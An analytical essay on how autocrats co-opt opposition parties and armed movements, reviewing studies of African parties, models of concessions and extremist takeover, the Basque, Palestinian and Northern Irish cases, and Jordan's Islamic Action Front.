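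A deal can also leave a party stronger. Arriola, DeVaro and Meng (2021), in *Democratic Subversion*, describe how Kenya's Raila Odinga joined President Daniel arap Moi's cabinet in 2001. Before he became a minister, his party gave a little over $3,000 a month to local projects at the rallies where Kenyan politicians traditionally courted voters. In the next 15 months, it gave more than $5,500 a month. In Senegal, Abdoulaye Wade served in President Abdou Diouf's cabinet and then defeated him in the 2000 election.

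Buckles allows for this possibility. If joining the government weakens the ruler or gives the party money and a break from repression, a leader may accept a smaller offer now and mobilise later. Activists who believe this is the plan may tolerate the deal for a while. Their patience presumably depends on how much they trust the leader, and she cannot announce the plan without warning the ruler.

### Which parties make deals

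Buckles tested his argument on opposition parties in African autocracies between 1990 and 2014. The dissertation's abstract gives 20 countries, but the sample lists 18. He included parties with at least one seat in parliament and counted a party as co-opted in any year when it held a cabinet post. Parties were co-opted in 296 of 1,741 party-years (one party observed for one year), or 17 percent.

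Researchers usually cannot observe the offers that leaders refuse. A party without a minister may have turned down a post, or the ruler may never have offered one. Buckles used a statistical method that estimates the ruler's decision to offer and the leader's decision to accept separately, although the data show only whether both happened. The method needs some factors that affect one decision but not the other, so he assumed that the party's age affects only the offer and its organisation affects only the acceptance.

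He found that parties with a strong organisation were around 10 percent less likely to accept an offer. Prominent secondary leaders made acceptance about 10 percent more likely in parties with a weak organisation, but less likely in those with a strong one. These results match the model's predictions. Newly installed leaders almost never accepted, while long-established ones were much more willing, perhaps because they were more secure or closer to retirement. A party's size made little difference to whether it received an offer.

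These results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Buckles counted a party as well organised if a reference book listed a street address for its headquarters, or a less exact address together with a telephone number, email address or website. Those details show that a party had an office, but they are a poor guide to how many activists it had or how they felt about the ruler. In his own theory, rulers consider the strength of a party's base before making an offer, so the method may also count parties that never received an offer as having refused one.

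When Buckles added ethnic polarisation and the age of the regime as controls, the sample shrank from 1,626 party-years to 980. The effect of organisation then disappeared for parties without secondary leaders but remained strong for parties with them. When he measured divisions by whether prominent members had recently left, organisation still made acceptance less likely.

Kavasoglu (2022) measured party organisation better and used a wider sample in *Party Organizations and the Dynamics of Autocratic Rule*. Country experts rated whether each party had permanent local offices, active local members, and ties to bodies such as unions and religious groups, and how far its decisions depended on one person. Parties can differ greatly in organisation. Chadema, an opposition party in Tanzania, built around 17,000 local branches, while observers called some branches of the Uganda People's Congress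 "dormant".

The study covered 316 parties in 63 electoral autocracies between 1970 and 2019. Each had won more than 5 percent of the vote. Most of the analysis compares the parties from one election to the next, which gives 586 observations. Kavasoglu counted a party as co-opted if it joined the ruler's electoral coalition, took a cabinet post, informally backed his election campaign or supported most of his government's policies. Of the 586 observations, 233, or 40 percent, met this broad definition.

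*Opposition Parties and Elite Co-optation in Electoral Autocracies* also found that parties with strong organisation and shared decision-making were co-opted less, especially if they were ideologically far from the ruler. Kavasoglu argues that well-organised parties can demand more because they can survive in opposition, while leaders who need approval from the party's lower ranks have less room to bargain. That need for approval gives activists influence before a deal, when they can veto it, as well as afterwards.

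The way Kavasoglu counted cabinet posts may exaggerate these relationships. Kavasoglu excluded a post if the politician who took it later resigned from the party or was expelled by its leaders. This is reasonable for a study of parties, since one defector does not commit the rest. But a well-organised party may be better at expelling people who make deals. The data would then record that party as not co-opted and omit some of the most severe reactions to deals.

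Both studies examine who makes deals, but neither measures how much support leaders lose by making them. Strong parties might refuse deals because they fear their activists, as Buckles argues, or because they expect to win power alone. If Buckles is right, the leaders with the most to lose usually refuse, so the deals researchers can observe come mainly from parties with few activists to alienate. Those parties might lose little support on average even if a deal would have ruined many of the parties that refused.

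The studies are also of limited relevance to Islamist parties. Buckles's sample leaves out Algeria, Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia, where some of the best-known Islamist parties have operated. Kavasoglu's measure of organisation is more useful because it includes ties to religious bodies. On this account, an Islamist party with a network of mosques and charities should be hard to co-opt, especially if its members want a very different state from the one the ruler defends.

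### Protest and division after a deal

If co-optation works as rulers hope, a party in the cabinet should avoid protesting. Buckles tested this with a database of protests, strikes and riots, using news reports to identify the parties behind them. Parties in the cabinet led a protest in 11 of 277 party-years (4.0 percent), compared with 76 of 1,370 (5.5 percent) for parties outside it. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from chance. The dissertation's abstract nevertheless presents this research as the first systematic evidence that political appointments reduce protest by parties.

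Parties rarely protested whether or not they held posts, so a real effect could easily fail to show up in the data. The data also cannot show what happened to activists who left. Opposition parties led only about a fifth of the protests against central governments in these countries. If members deserted a co-opted party and marched with a union or a student group instead, Buckles's figures would show the party protesting less, even though the same people were still protesting against the ruler. He mentions something similar in Egypt and Tunisia, where activists who had lost faith in the established opposition parties played a key part in the uprisings of 2011.

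A ruler may benefit from a deal even if it does not reduce protest, because it can divide his opponents at the next election. Arriola and colleagues studied 135 presidential elections in 35 African countries between 1990 and 2016. In 62 percent of them, the incumbent had appointed at least one opposition politician to the cabinet during the preceding term. Controlling for the electoral system, ethnic divisions, national income and other factors, they found that such an appointment was associated with about two more candidates at the next election (the average across all the elections was 8.6).

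In Cameroon, for example, President Paul Biya won only 40 percent of the vote in 1992 and then brought eight opposition members into his cabinet. Five opposition candidates had run that year, and the median one took 4 percent. In 2011, after many more such appointments, 22 opposition candidates ran, and the median one took less than 1 percent.

The result held when Arriola and colleagues excluded candidates with a tiny share of the vote, and when they accounted for fraud, violence and the number of candidates at the previous election. They calculated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 6.7 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the result. But they also found that weaker presidents appoint more opponents, and a president who looks beatable may attract extra challengers regardless of whom he appoints to his cabinet.

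More importantly for the rival prediction, Arriola and colleagues attribute these divisions to politicians seeking posts, not to angry activists. In their model, politicians see that the president rewards opponents with posts, so each runs separately to show how many votes he could bring to a bargain. In Benin's 2001 election, Bruno Amoussou ran against the president he was serving as a minister, finished fourth of 17 candidates and got his post back. In Malawi, politicians left the main opposition party before the 2004 election and founded two new parties, whose leaders then joined the cabinet.

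A splinter group can therefore form because some members want their own deal or because others cannot forgive their leaders for making one. Counting candidates does not distinguish these motives, but the difference matters greatly to a ruler. Ambitious politicians who split off are likely to be open to the next offer, while members who left in disgust may refuse any offer, and a few may turn to violence.

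### Lost votes and loyal voters

In Zimbabwe, the main opposition party lost votes after making a deal with the regime. The party, the Movement for Democratic Change, had grown with the help of the country's trade union federation, which gave it a national organisation and recruited many of its members. After the regime stole the 2008 election, the party entered a government of national unity. It received the post of prime minister and nearly half of the ministries, an unusually large share, as the model predicts for a party with a strong base.

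Buckles, drawing on work by Adrienne LeBas, reports that cooperation wore away the party's activist base. The party gave up its strategy of mass mobilisation, lost organisational momentum and then had its worst election result until then. He suggests that foreign governments may have delayed a real change of government by pressing for power-sharing.

The case fits the theory of credibility costs well, but the election result is uncertain evidence for it. The regime had stolen one election and might have interfered with the next, and voters may have blamed the party for its record in office as much as for sharing power. The weakening of the activist base is better evidence because it connects the deal to the defeat. It also suggests that winning valuable posts does not protect a party, since the posts compensated the leaders but not the people who had done the organising.

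Other co-opted parties keep their voters. In *Why Vote for a Co-Opted Party?*, Kosterina notes evidence that voters often do not punish opposition parties that let a government consolidate its power. This is puzzling because voters ought to remove such parties, and parties that expected to be removed would never agree to be co-opted. In standard models, voters support these parties because the parties have built up good reputations. Kosterina develops a formal theory of this continued support.

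Supporters may also stay loyal, whatever the party's reputation, because they expect it to deliver local benefits. Suppose a voter values an independent opposition at 5 and a new local clinic at 2. If she thinks voting for an independent party has a one in ten chance of producing such an opposition, that vote is worth 0.5 to her. If a co-opted party's minister has an even chance of delivering the clinic, a vote for his party is worth 1, so she may vote for it even if she dislikes the deal. Odinga's spending in Kenya shows how a cabinet post can fund this kind of appeal.

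Buckles's model and Kosterina's puzzle are compatible because they concern different parts of a party's base. Activists give their time and risk arrest, usually for a cause, so they lose their reason to help if a deal abandons it. Voters give up much less, and they have to choose from the parties on the ballot. Buckles's model should apply best to a party that needs volunteers to survive and whose volunteers have another group to join. Continued support is more likely where a party depends on voters who want local services and see no better opposition party.

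As long as activists angered by the deal have no party of their own, a loyal voter who shares their view has few ways to express it. If they register a splinter party, she can vote for it, and the old party faces outbidding from people who know its members and its record. A ruler who wants his new partners to keep their voters therefore has a reason to deny the splinter a licence, even though this gives the splinter's members one more argument against taking part in legal politics.

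An election result may hide much of a party's loss of credibility, because activists can leave even when voters stay. A party might keep nine-tenths of its voters after joining a government but lose half of the people who used to run its branches and fill its rallies. It would still look like a valuable partner to the ruler, who would discover the loss only when he needed its leaders to calm a crowd and they no longer could.

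## How a deal with moderates can strengthen a hostile faction

When activists abandon leaders who have made a deal with the ruler, he needs to know where those activists have gone and who now leads the opponents he has not won over. Research on armed groups has examined these questions more closely than research on parties has. Governments have often made concessions to part of an armed movement and then seen killings increase, and several scholars have tried to explain why.

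Concessions can help a hostile faction in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a movement has 600 moderate members and 400 hardliners, and the moderates' leaders make peace with the government. If 100 moderates find the terms shameful and join the hardliners, the hostile faction grows to 500. This defection is part of the deal's credibility cost. Even if nobody defects, the 400 hardliners gain by takeover, because they now control what remains of the movement and no longer have to compromise with the moderates. The hardliners may also attack more often during the negotiations to try to wreck the deal, a tactic political scientists call spoiling.

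Better terms might prevent defection, but they would not prevent a hardliner takeover, which happens whenever the moderates accept the deal and the hardliners refuse it. Spoiling should stop once the deal has failed or become secure, whereas a takeover can keep violence high for years.

### A model of takeover

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's 2005 paper *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* models a government facing a movement of moderates and extremists. The two factions differ only in how much they value defeating the government. In each round, the government first offers the moderates concessions worth *k*. If they accept, they lay down their weapons, come out of hiding, and cannot return to violence. The extremists then decide whether to accept as well.

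Those who have accepted the deal choose whether to help the government against their former allies, which lowers their own payoff by *c*. At the same time, the government chooses whether to keep its promise. The remaining fighters decide how much violence to attempt, and the government decides how much to spend on stopping them. The game repeats until one side wins.

The government offers the moderates exactly what they could expect to gain by fighting on. The extremists refuse the same offer because they value victory more and so expect more from fighting. The offer a leader will accept here depends on her side's chance of winning, rather than on the risk of losing her activists, as in Buckles's model.

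A government may accept a deal with moderates that leaves it facing a more militant enemy, because the moderates know their old organisation from the inside. Their information makes security spending more effective, so the government spends more on it. Bueno de Mesquita gives several examples. Italy used former members of left-wing armed groups as informants, and in the 1940s the Haganah, the main Jewish militia in Palestine, worked with the British against the more extreme Irgun and Lehi.

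### When violence rises and when it falls

The level of violence after a deal depends largely on how much money and equipment the extremists keep. Bueno de Mesquita uses *η* (eta) for the share they keep after the moderates leave. It falls below 1 if donors stop giving, the moderates take funds with them, or the extremists lose control of the movement's businesses.

These numbers are invented for illustration. A movement has resources of 100. The moderates would spend 30 on violence and the extremists 70, with the rest going to schools, clinics or the leaders' pockets. If the factions have equal influence, the movement spends 50 on violence. After the deal, the extremists alone decide, and they still spend 70 percent of what they have. If *η* is 0.9, they keep 90 and spend 63 on violence. If *η* is 0.5, they keep 50 and spend 35. Violence rises only if *η* is above about 0.71, although in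 both cases the movement spends a larger share of its resources on violence than before.

A takeover by the extremists also matters less if the moderates never restrained the movement much. If the extremists had held 90% of the influence before the deal, the movement would already have been spending 66, and losing the moderates could add at most 4.

A deal can increase the violence in each round but reduce the total by shortening the conflict. Let *σ* be the chance that the government defeats the movement in a given round, and *π* the chance that a surviving movement defeats the government. The expected length of the conflict is then 1/[*σ* + (1 − *σ*)*π*] rounds. Suppose that before the deal *σ* is 0.10 and *π* is 0.02, so the conflict should last about 8.5 rounds. With the moderates' help *σ* rises to 0.25, and with more militant opponents *π* rises to 0.03, which shortens the conflict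 to about 3.7 rounds. The original conflict, at 50 units of violence a round, would produce about 424 units, and the shorter one, at 63 a round, about 231. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that conflicts with a negotiated settlement should be more violent but shorter, provided the extremists keep enough resources.

### Why both factions cannot accept

In the model, no offer can bring in both factions. If both disarmed, the government would have no one left to fight and would stop needing their help, so they would have nothing to withhold if it broke its promises. Because the factions foresee this, at least one stays out. The moderates' best guarantee that the government will keep its promises is the survival of the faction that is still fighting.

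Even while an enemy is still fighting, cooperation lasts only if both sides expect it to continue for some time. The former fighters keep helping if (*k* − *c*)/*k* is greater than *σ* + (1 − *σ*)*π*, the chance that the conflict ends in the current round. If the concessions (*k*) are worth 10 and helping (*c*) costs 2, they help as long as that chance is below 0.8. If helping costs 8, the threshold falls to 0.2, and they would refuse in the example above, where the chance of an ending after the deal is about 0.27. A government that is about to win is therefore an unreliable partner, because it will soon have no reason to make concessions.

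Moderates have reason to restrain extremists before a deal, because they get a better offer if they control the movement, and to go easy on them afterwards. A government may instead want the moderates' control to weaken before a deal, because moderates who are losing control will settle sooner and for less. Bueno de Mesquita says that Israel followed such a strategy during the First Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987. It supported an emerging Islamic movement, from which Hamas and Islamic Jihad grew, as a challenge to the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO).

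The claim that somebody must stay outside the deal depends on its assumptions, and I would question the one that a faction which accepts can never fight again. The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) supported Northern Ireland's peace process in the 1990s, but an official assessment in 2015 concluded that it still existed in a reduced form, with a senior leadership and an Army Council, according to 4ni's *Burrows Seeks New Security Review Of Provisional IRA And Paramilitary Groups* (2026). This does not show that the IRA could have resumed its campaign, but former fighters who keep some capacity to fight can punish a broken promise without a hostile faction outside the deal.

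Other guarantees are possible. Outside monitors can check that both sides comply, and a government that joins the European Union risks expulsion if it mistreats a minority, as Kydd and Walter point out in *The Strategies of Terrorism*. The model also leaves out ceasefires, because Bueno de Mesquita assumes that enemies who are still fighting do not communicate well enough to agree to reduce violence together. This assumption makes some extremists look more implacable than they are.

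### Basque violence after autonomy

ETA, an armed group that wanted an independent Basque state, killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977, about 7 a year. Spain granted the Basque Country partial autonomy in 1978, and ETA killed 235 people between 1978 and 1980, about 78 a year. According to Bueno de Mesquita, the number of deaths did not return to its earlier level in the 1980s or for much of the 1990s.

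ETA also divided in the way the model requires. *Terrorist Factions* (Bueno de Mesquita 2008) describes how it split in the late 1970s, over whether Basque separatists should take part in ordinary politics, into the more moderate ETA-politico militar and the more extreme ETA-militar. Over time, older members accepted amnesties and joined legal parties while younger ones formed more radical factions.

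But Spain was also becoming a democracy after the death of the dictator Francisco Franco, so the two death tolls mostly compare a dictatorship with the state that replaced it. ETA may have found it easier to organise under the new system, whatever the government offered. Goldie Shabad and Francisco José Llera Ramo blamed a "culture of violence" that kept ETA from giving up its methods. Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler proposed the general explanation that concessions can make a government look weak and so invite more attacks.

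The dates are also imprecise, since the higher total includes all of 1978, and some of those killings may have come before autonomy. Governments may be more willing to make concessions when a movement is already becoming more dangerous, so rising violence may have been a cause of the offer as well as a result. Counting deaths by faction would be a better test, because if extremists took over, their wing should be responsible for the increase. The model's other prediction, that concessions shorten a conflict, is also doubtful here, because people were still being killed at a high rate more than a decade after the concession. But nobody knows how long the conflict would have lasted without autonomy.

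### Spoiling and outbidding

Extremists can wreck a deal without defeating either side. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter 2002) argues that they do this by exploiting mistrust between the moderates who are trying to negotiate. After an attack, the government has to decide whether its new partners were unable or unwilling to stop it, and it usually cannot see how hard they tried.

Attacks do more damage to a government's trust in moderates when the moderates look strong. Suppose a government puts the chance that its partners are sincere at 70 percent. If sincere partners would prevent 90 percent of attacks and insincere ones 30 percent, a successful attack lowers that estimate to 25 percent. If the partners are so weak that even sincere ones would prevent only 40 percent, the same attack lowers the estimate to about 67 percent. Kydd and Walter think this is why Hamas's attacks were so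 effective after Yasser Arafat, the PLO's leader, won the Palestinian election of 1996. Israelis concluded that he was powerful enough to crack down on Hamas and was choosing not to.

Their suspicion may have been rational. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, moderates who have made a deal have a reason to leave some extremists in place, so a government that knows this should be quicker to doubt the moderates. The two theories therefore reinforce each other, although they are presented separately.

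Outbidding has a different audience, the population a group wants to lead. Kydd and Walter say it arises when groups compete for that leadership and people are unsure which group best represents them. A group uses violence as a costly signal that it is a determined defender of the cause and not a tool of the enemy. Because the enemy is not the main audience, an attack may be worthwhile to the group even if it wins no concession and stops no treaty.

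People may prefer the more hard-line group without sharing its views. A hard-line negotiator can hold out for a better offer, and if the enemy will not compromise at all, a group that is ready to fight is more useful than one that is good at negotiating. People also know that income and power tempt leaders in office to settle for too little, so they may choose somebody more extreme than themselves to compensate. This last reason connects outbidding to co-optation, because once a leader accepts a ministry, her rivals can plausibly argue that it will tempt her in this way, even if she has conceded nothing yet.

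Peru's Shining Path, a Marxist group, took up arms in 1980, when the military handed power to an elected government and other left-wing groups chose electoral politics. Fighting set it apart from these rivals, and it also assassinated some of their members. Kydd and Walter suggest that governments respond to outbidding by protecting peaceful groups and making sure their supporters see results, or by encouraging the opposition to unite. A united opposition can keep a bargain but is also stronger, so a ruler may prefer to co-opt opponents one at a time. Doing so may create the competition that produces outbidding.

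### Israel and the Palestinians

The Oslo Accords of 1993 gave a new Palestinian Authority limited control over parts of Gaza and the West Bank. In return, the PLO recognised Israel and promised to act against violent groups. Hamas and Islamic Jihad rejected the agreement. Palestinian attacks killed more people in the four years after Oslo than in the fifteen years before it.

Bueno de Mesquita tried to measure how much of this was spoiling. He counted the month of each major negotiation or election, and the months just before and after it, as an opportunity to spoil. Between September 1993 and September 2000, attacks killed an average of 4.6 people a month during these periods and 4.5 at other times. When he extended the data to the end of 2002, the averages were 5.1 and 10.2, because the Second Intifada, a much more violent uprising, began after most of the negotiations were over.

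Spoiling alone therefore looks like a poor explanation for the increase. But the monthly totals varied so widely that a modest spoiling effect could easily have gone undetected, and ruling out spoiling would not show that takeover was the cause. The Second Intifada also raises a problem for the model. The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, a collection of cells affiliated with Fatah, the dominant faction of the PLO, carried out some of the suicide bombings. Bueno de Mesquita lists the Brigades with the extremists who rejected Oslo, yet their ties were to the faction that had signed it. Some of the violence may thus have come from the side that was supposed to have stopped fighting for good.

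Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, viewed conciliation more favourably. Using software and manual checks, they identified Israeli actions towards Palestinians in 243,448 Reuters articles from 1987 to 2004 and classified them on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly force. They then compared each month's actions with the number of Palestinian attacks in the next month, controlling for attacks in the previous four months. Repression never preceded a fall in attacks. During the Second Intifada, each additional conciliatory action was associated with about 5 percent fewer attacks.

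During the First Intifada and the Oslo years, a few Israeli conciliatory actions preceded more Palestinian attacks, and only a large number preceded fewer. Dugan and Chenoweth's published estimates imply that attacks peaked after months with about 7 such actions in the First Intifada, when the monthly average was 4, and about 12 in the Oslo years, when the average was 10. In a typical month of either period, then, one more conciliatory action predicted a rise in attacks. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that Palestinians doubted Israel's sincerity when it took only a few such actions.

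The number of attacks after concessions also depended on who benefited. In the First Intifada, small numbers of concessions to militants, such as prisoner releases, were followed by more attacks, while concessions to the Palestinian public had no clear effect. In the Second Intifada, concessions to the public were followed by fewer attacks. Bueno de Mesquita's model can accommodate this decrease because fighters also enjoy benefits that go to everyone, such as autonomy. The more they gain without winning, the fewer resources they should be willing to commit to victory.

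The study is good evidence against the idea that conciliation always encourages violence. It is weaker evidence about whether a hostile faction takes over. It counted optimistic remarks as well as troop withdrawals as "conciliatory actions", and its month-to-month comparisons would largely miss a slow change in who leads a movement. The data on attacks also omit 1993, the year of the Oslo agreement. Israel used some repression in every month, so the study can't show what conciliation alone would have done.

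### Northern Ireland's small splinters

The Real IRA broke away from the Provisional IRA over the peace process that led to the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. A few months after the agreement, the Real IRA bombed Omagh in the deadliest attack in thirty years of conflict. The Provisionals then helped the police crack down on the Real IRA. Despite the bombing, the overall number of deaths from republican violence did not rise.

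Bueno de Mesquita treats this as a case of low *η*. The splinters were more militant than the Provisionals but small, and they never gained the older organisation's American fundraising network or its legal and criminal businesses. The explanation is plausible, although he offered it after the outcome was known. A stricter test would be to estimate, before a deal, the resources a hostile faction is likely to keep, and then see whether violence follows.

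Dissident republican groups have stayed small but have not disappeared. In April 2026 the New IRA set off a car bomb outside a police station in Dunmurry, according to The Irish Times' *Dissident republicans* (2026). Experts told the newspaper that the security services were "on top of things" but that significant risks remained. In *The Renaissance of the Dissident Republican Threat*, published that September by the British defence institute RUSI, Aaron Edwards argues that the threat is changing and that officials must keep up with it. The settlement has survived for 28 years with part of the republican movement still outside it.

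### From armed groups to legal parties

In Bueno de Mesquita's 2008 model, a better legal route into politics makes an armed group smaller and more extreme. Supporters can choose between the existing group, a more extreme splinter and peaceful politics, and the group's leader wants as many members as possible. When peaceful politics becomes more attractive, her most moderate supporters leave. She then loses fewer members than before by taking a harder line, and doing so leaves less room for a splinter to win supporters by being more extreme. She becomes more extreme and a splinter becomes less likely, but any splinter that does form is more extreme too.

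This partly contradicts the fear that inclusion breeds splinters, but the model allows splinters only on the extreme side and assumes that nobody's views change. One of its author's examples, the Continuity IRA, split from the Provisionals over legal politics. It broke away in the mid-1980s, when the Provisionals dropped their refusal to take part in parliament, more than a decade before the peace agreement.

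The takeover effect should usually be weaker among legal parties. Moderates who join a government tend to keep the party's name, offices and money, so the hardliners who walk out start with little, as the Real IRA did. They are more dangerous if they already control mosques or charities or have a foreign sponsor. They may also neither have nor want weapons, in which case a more militant opposition means angrier speeches and boycotts. The armed-group models fit better where legal politicians and fighters compete for the same supporters, as with Turkey's Kurdish parties and the PKK, or where a party's partner in government faces an armed rival such as Yemen's Houthi movement.

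Spoiling and outbidding can work without weapons. At the Algiers rally in 1991, a child's slogan undid much of the Islamic Salvation Front's effort to look moderate, whether or not anyone intended that. Outbidding applies even more directly to parties, because they compete in elections for supporters who cannot be sure what their leaders will do in office.

The problem of broken promises also applies to political parties. Party leaders can rarely offer information about hidden cells, but they can denounce militants, discourage recruits and keep protests calm. If a ruler licensed the party for these services, he has less reason to let it keep its seats once the militants are gone. Its leaders may therefore have been safer while the militants were still a threat to him.

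## Jordan: the Islamic Action Front from 1989 to 2026

Jordan's kings tolerated the Muslim Brotherhood for decades partly because it was useful to them. The state accepted it as a legal organisation in 1946. According to Wagemakers's *Things Fall Apart* (2021), the Brotherhood often sided with the monarchy in regional and domestic crises, and the kings let it grow in return. The Carnegie Endowment's *Jordan and Its Islamic Movement* (2006) still described the two sides as political rivals, but warned that regional events were straining the peace between them. In 2025 the state banned the Brotherhood, but its party, which held more seats in parliament than ever before, remained legal.

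### Elections and electoral laws

In April 1989 price rises set off riots in the southern town of Ma'an, and King Hussein responded by calling the first parliamentary election since 1967. Parties were still illegal, but the Brotherhood, which the state treated as a charity, could campaign openly. It won 22 of the 80 seats, and other Islamists won about a dozen more. In January 1991, during the Gulf crisis, five Brotherhood members became ministers. They lost their posts about six months later, when the king changed the government.

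Muhammad Abu Faris, one of the Brotherhood's most hard-line scholars, wrote a book against sharing power in systems he called *jahili*, meaning ignorant of Islam. *Jordan's Brotherhood after the Terrorist Incidents* (2026), an opinion piece in Al-Majalla, notes that he was a member of parliament in 1991. The two positions could be compatible, because a deputy can attack the government from his seat, whereas a minister has to answer for what it does. Abu Faris lost the argument over accepting ministries but stayed in the Brotherhood.

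After parties became legal in 1992, the Brotherhood founded the Islamic Action Front. The king then changed the voting system by decree before the 1993 election, giving each voter one vote instead of as many as their district had seats.

A hypothetical district with five seats and 100,000 voters, 30,000 of them Islamists, shows why this mattered. Under the old system, each voter had five votes, so the Islamists could give the same five candidates 30,000 votes each. If other voters backed a relative first and scattered their remaining votes, no rival might reach 30,000, and the Islamists would win every seat. Under the new system, each voter had one vote, so the Islamists had only 30,000 in total. If four large families each gave a relative 12,000 votes, the Islamists could win at most two seats, and only by splitting their votes roughly evenly between two candidates. If they ran five candidates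 with 6,000 votes each, they might win just one seat.

The districts also favoured the king's supporters. Rural areas had more seats per voter than Amman and Zarqa, the large cities where many Jordanians of Palestinian origin live and where the Islamists were strong.

| Election | Seats won by the Brotherhood or its party | Seats in the chamber | Share | Voting system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 22 | 80 | 28% | As many votes as seats in the district |
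| 1993 | 16 | 80 | 20% | One vote per person |
| 1997 | Boycott | 80 | – | One vote per person |
| 2003 | 17 | 110 | 15% | One vote per person |
| 2007 | 6 | 110 | 5% | One vote per person |
| 2010 | Boycott | 120 | – | One vote per person |
| 2013 | Boycott | 150 | – | One district vote, plus 27 seats for national lists |
| 2016 | 15 (including 5 allies) | 130 | 12% | Open lists in districts |
| 2020 | 10 (including allies) | 130 | 8% | Open lists in districts |
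| 2024 | 31 | 138 | 22% | Open lists in districts, plus 41 seats for national party lists |

The fall from 22 seats to 16 in 1993 is therefore weak evidence that the movement had lost supporters. The next year Jordan signed a peace treaty with Israel, and parliament ratified it over the opposition of the party's deputies. The party boycotted the 1997 election to protest the voting law, the treaty and new restrictions on the press.

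The elections of 2003 and 2007 are easier to compare, because neither the voting system nor the number of seats changed between them. The party fell from 17 seats to 6. Wagemakers calls this its worst result since the 1950s and attributes it partly to lost popularity. But the party ran only 22 candidates in 2007, down from 30 in 2003, and fraud may have reduced the number of seats it won. It had withdrawn from that summer's municipal elections on polling day, alleging that the state was rigging them.

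The 2024 election gives a rare measure of how much electoral rules matter, because Jordanians voted in two contests on the same day. The party won 17 of the 41 seats reserved for national party lists (41 percent), but only 14 of the 97 district seats (14 percent). Part of the gap arises because lists with less than 2.5 percent of the vote won no seats, which raised the share of the larger lists. Many Jordanians may also prefer a relative or a local patron as their district representative. Even so, the same voters can make a party look marginal under one set of rules and dominant under another. The election also took place eleven months into the war in Gaza, which the party made central to its campaign, so its best result in 35 years may owe more to the war than to anything it had done in parliament.

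### Debate and voting inside the party

The best-known evidence that inclusion led to moderation in Jordan comes from Schwedler's 2006 book, which compares the Islamic Action Front with Islah, an Islamist party in Yemen. Both parties took part in elections in the 1990s and had practical reasons to work with secular rivals. If those reasons were enough to change a party's outlook, both should have moderated. After nearly four years of fieldwork in the two countries, Schwedler concluded that only the Jordanian party had.

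Schwedler defines moderation as movement from "a relatively closed and rigid worldview" to one more tolerant of other perspectives. By the mid-1990s, the Islamic Action Front was routinely cooperating with leftists and liberals. She traces this change to long internal debates over whether Islam permitted members to take part in pluralist politics. The members then voted, and even the dissenters kept to the result.

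Schwedler argues that holding these debates mattered more than their content. A member who had thought it unimaginable to share a platform with a socialist heard religious arguments for doing so, and then had to act on the decision. Omar Ashour's work on armed groups suggests that a revered leader has to supply such arguments. Schwedler did not find such a leader necessary in Jordan, where the vote gave the change its authority.

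Such a procedure should also reduce how much credibility a movement loses by dealing with a regime. Leaders who strike a bargain in private take all the blame for it, whereas members who have voted on it share the responsibility. Those who lost the vote can still hope to win the next one. Abu Faris could publicly oppose joining a government and still belong to a movement that had joined one.

A comparison of only two parties cannot isolate the effect of how they make decisions, because they are in different countries and differ in many other ways. Browers's objection that moderation may begin before inclusion also applies here. If moderates had a majority in the Jordanian party from the start, the votes would have revealed its position without changing it. The dissenters' discipline is harder to explain this way, but it is a change in behaviour and does not show that they came to agree.

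The rule that losers accept the vote also does not inherently favour moderation, since a hard-line majority could use it to bind the moderates.

### Issues the party would not discuss

Clark (2006), in *The conditions of Islamist moderation*, came to a less hopeful conclusion about the same party. She studied its cooperation with rivals in the opposition committee mentioned earlier, the Higher Committee for the Coordination of National Opposition Parties, and found that it did not extend to issues that many of the Islamists thought sharia had settled.

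Family law is one example of such limits. In 2001 the government issued a temporary law that let a woman divorce without her husband's consent if she gave up her financial claims on him. When the law came before the lower house in 2003, Islamist deputies helped vote it down. Leftists who wanted to keep it needed other allies, even if they had marched with the Islamists against the treaty with Israel.

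Schwedler's and Clark's findings hardly conflict. Schwedler also found that the party had red lines and had changed only some of its positions. By her definition, a party that used to shun leftists and now signs statements with them has become more moderate, regardless of its position on divorce. Clark asked whether working with rivals made Islamists more flexible on the issues that divided them, and found that on questions of sharia it did not.

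Schwedler and Clark disagree about how firm a red line is. Schwedler argued that red lines can move because debate can make a forbidden act justifiable. In Clark's study, they did not move. Deciding between the two accounts would require an issue that the party had considered closed and later put to a vote. Joining a government comes close, since Abu Faris thought religion forbade it, but other Brothers had never accepted that the question was closed.

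The committee may also have been a poor setting for changing minds. Members could keep it going by avoiding whatever divided them, and if they did, they would seldom have had to answer a rival's best argument about women's rights or religious law. Schwedler and Clark's *Islamist-Leftist Cooperation in the Arab World* describes this pattern in Egypt, where participants avoided controversial topics for the sake of unity. Anger at the treaty and at the shrinking room for opposition did much to bring the Jordanian parties together, so their cooperation may owe as much to what the regime took away after 1993 as to what it had offered in 1989.

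### The rise of the hawks

Jordanian journalists and many scholars divide the Brotherhood into "hawks" and "doves". The hawks are usually less willing to compromise on religious questions or join an "un-Islamic" government, while the doves are more pragmatic. Wagemakers considers the labels accurate but crude, because members also disagreed over whether to concentrate on preaching or politics, whether to put Palestine or Jordan first, and how far to work with non-Islamists. Some of these divisions overlapped with the divide between Jordanians of Palestinian origin and those from families east of the Jordan River.

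Doves led the Brotherhood from 1994 to 2008. The last of them, Salim al-Falahat, took over in March 2006, and his relations with the state deteriorated almost at once. In April the government announced that it had found a Hamas weapons cache, a claim the Brotherhood called a fabrication. In June an American air strike killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the Jordanian head of al-Qaeda in Iraq, whose group had bombed three hotels in Amman the year before. Four Islamic Action Front deputies attended his family's wake, probably out of respect for their constituents. Eleven non-Islamist deputies went too, but the police arrested only the four Islamists, and a court imprisoned two of them. In July the government took control of the Brotherhood's main charity, citing corruption. A court later dismissed the charges, but the government kept control.

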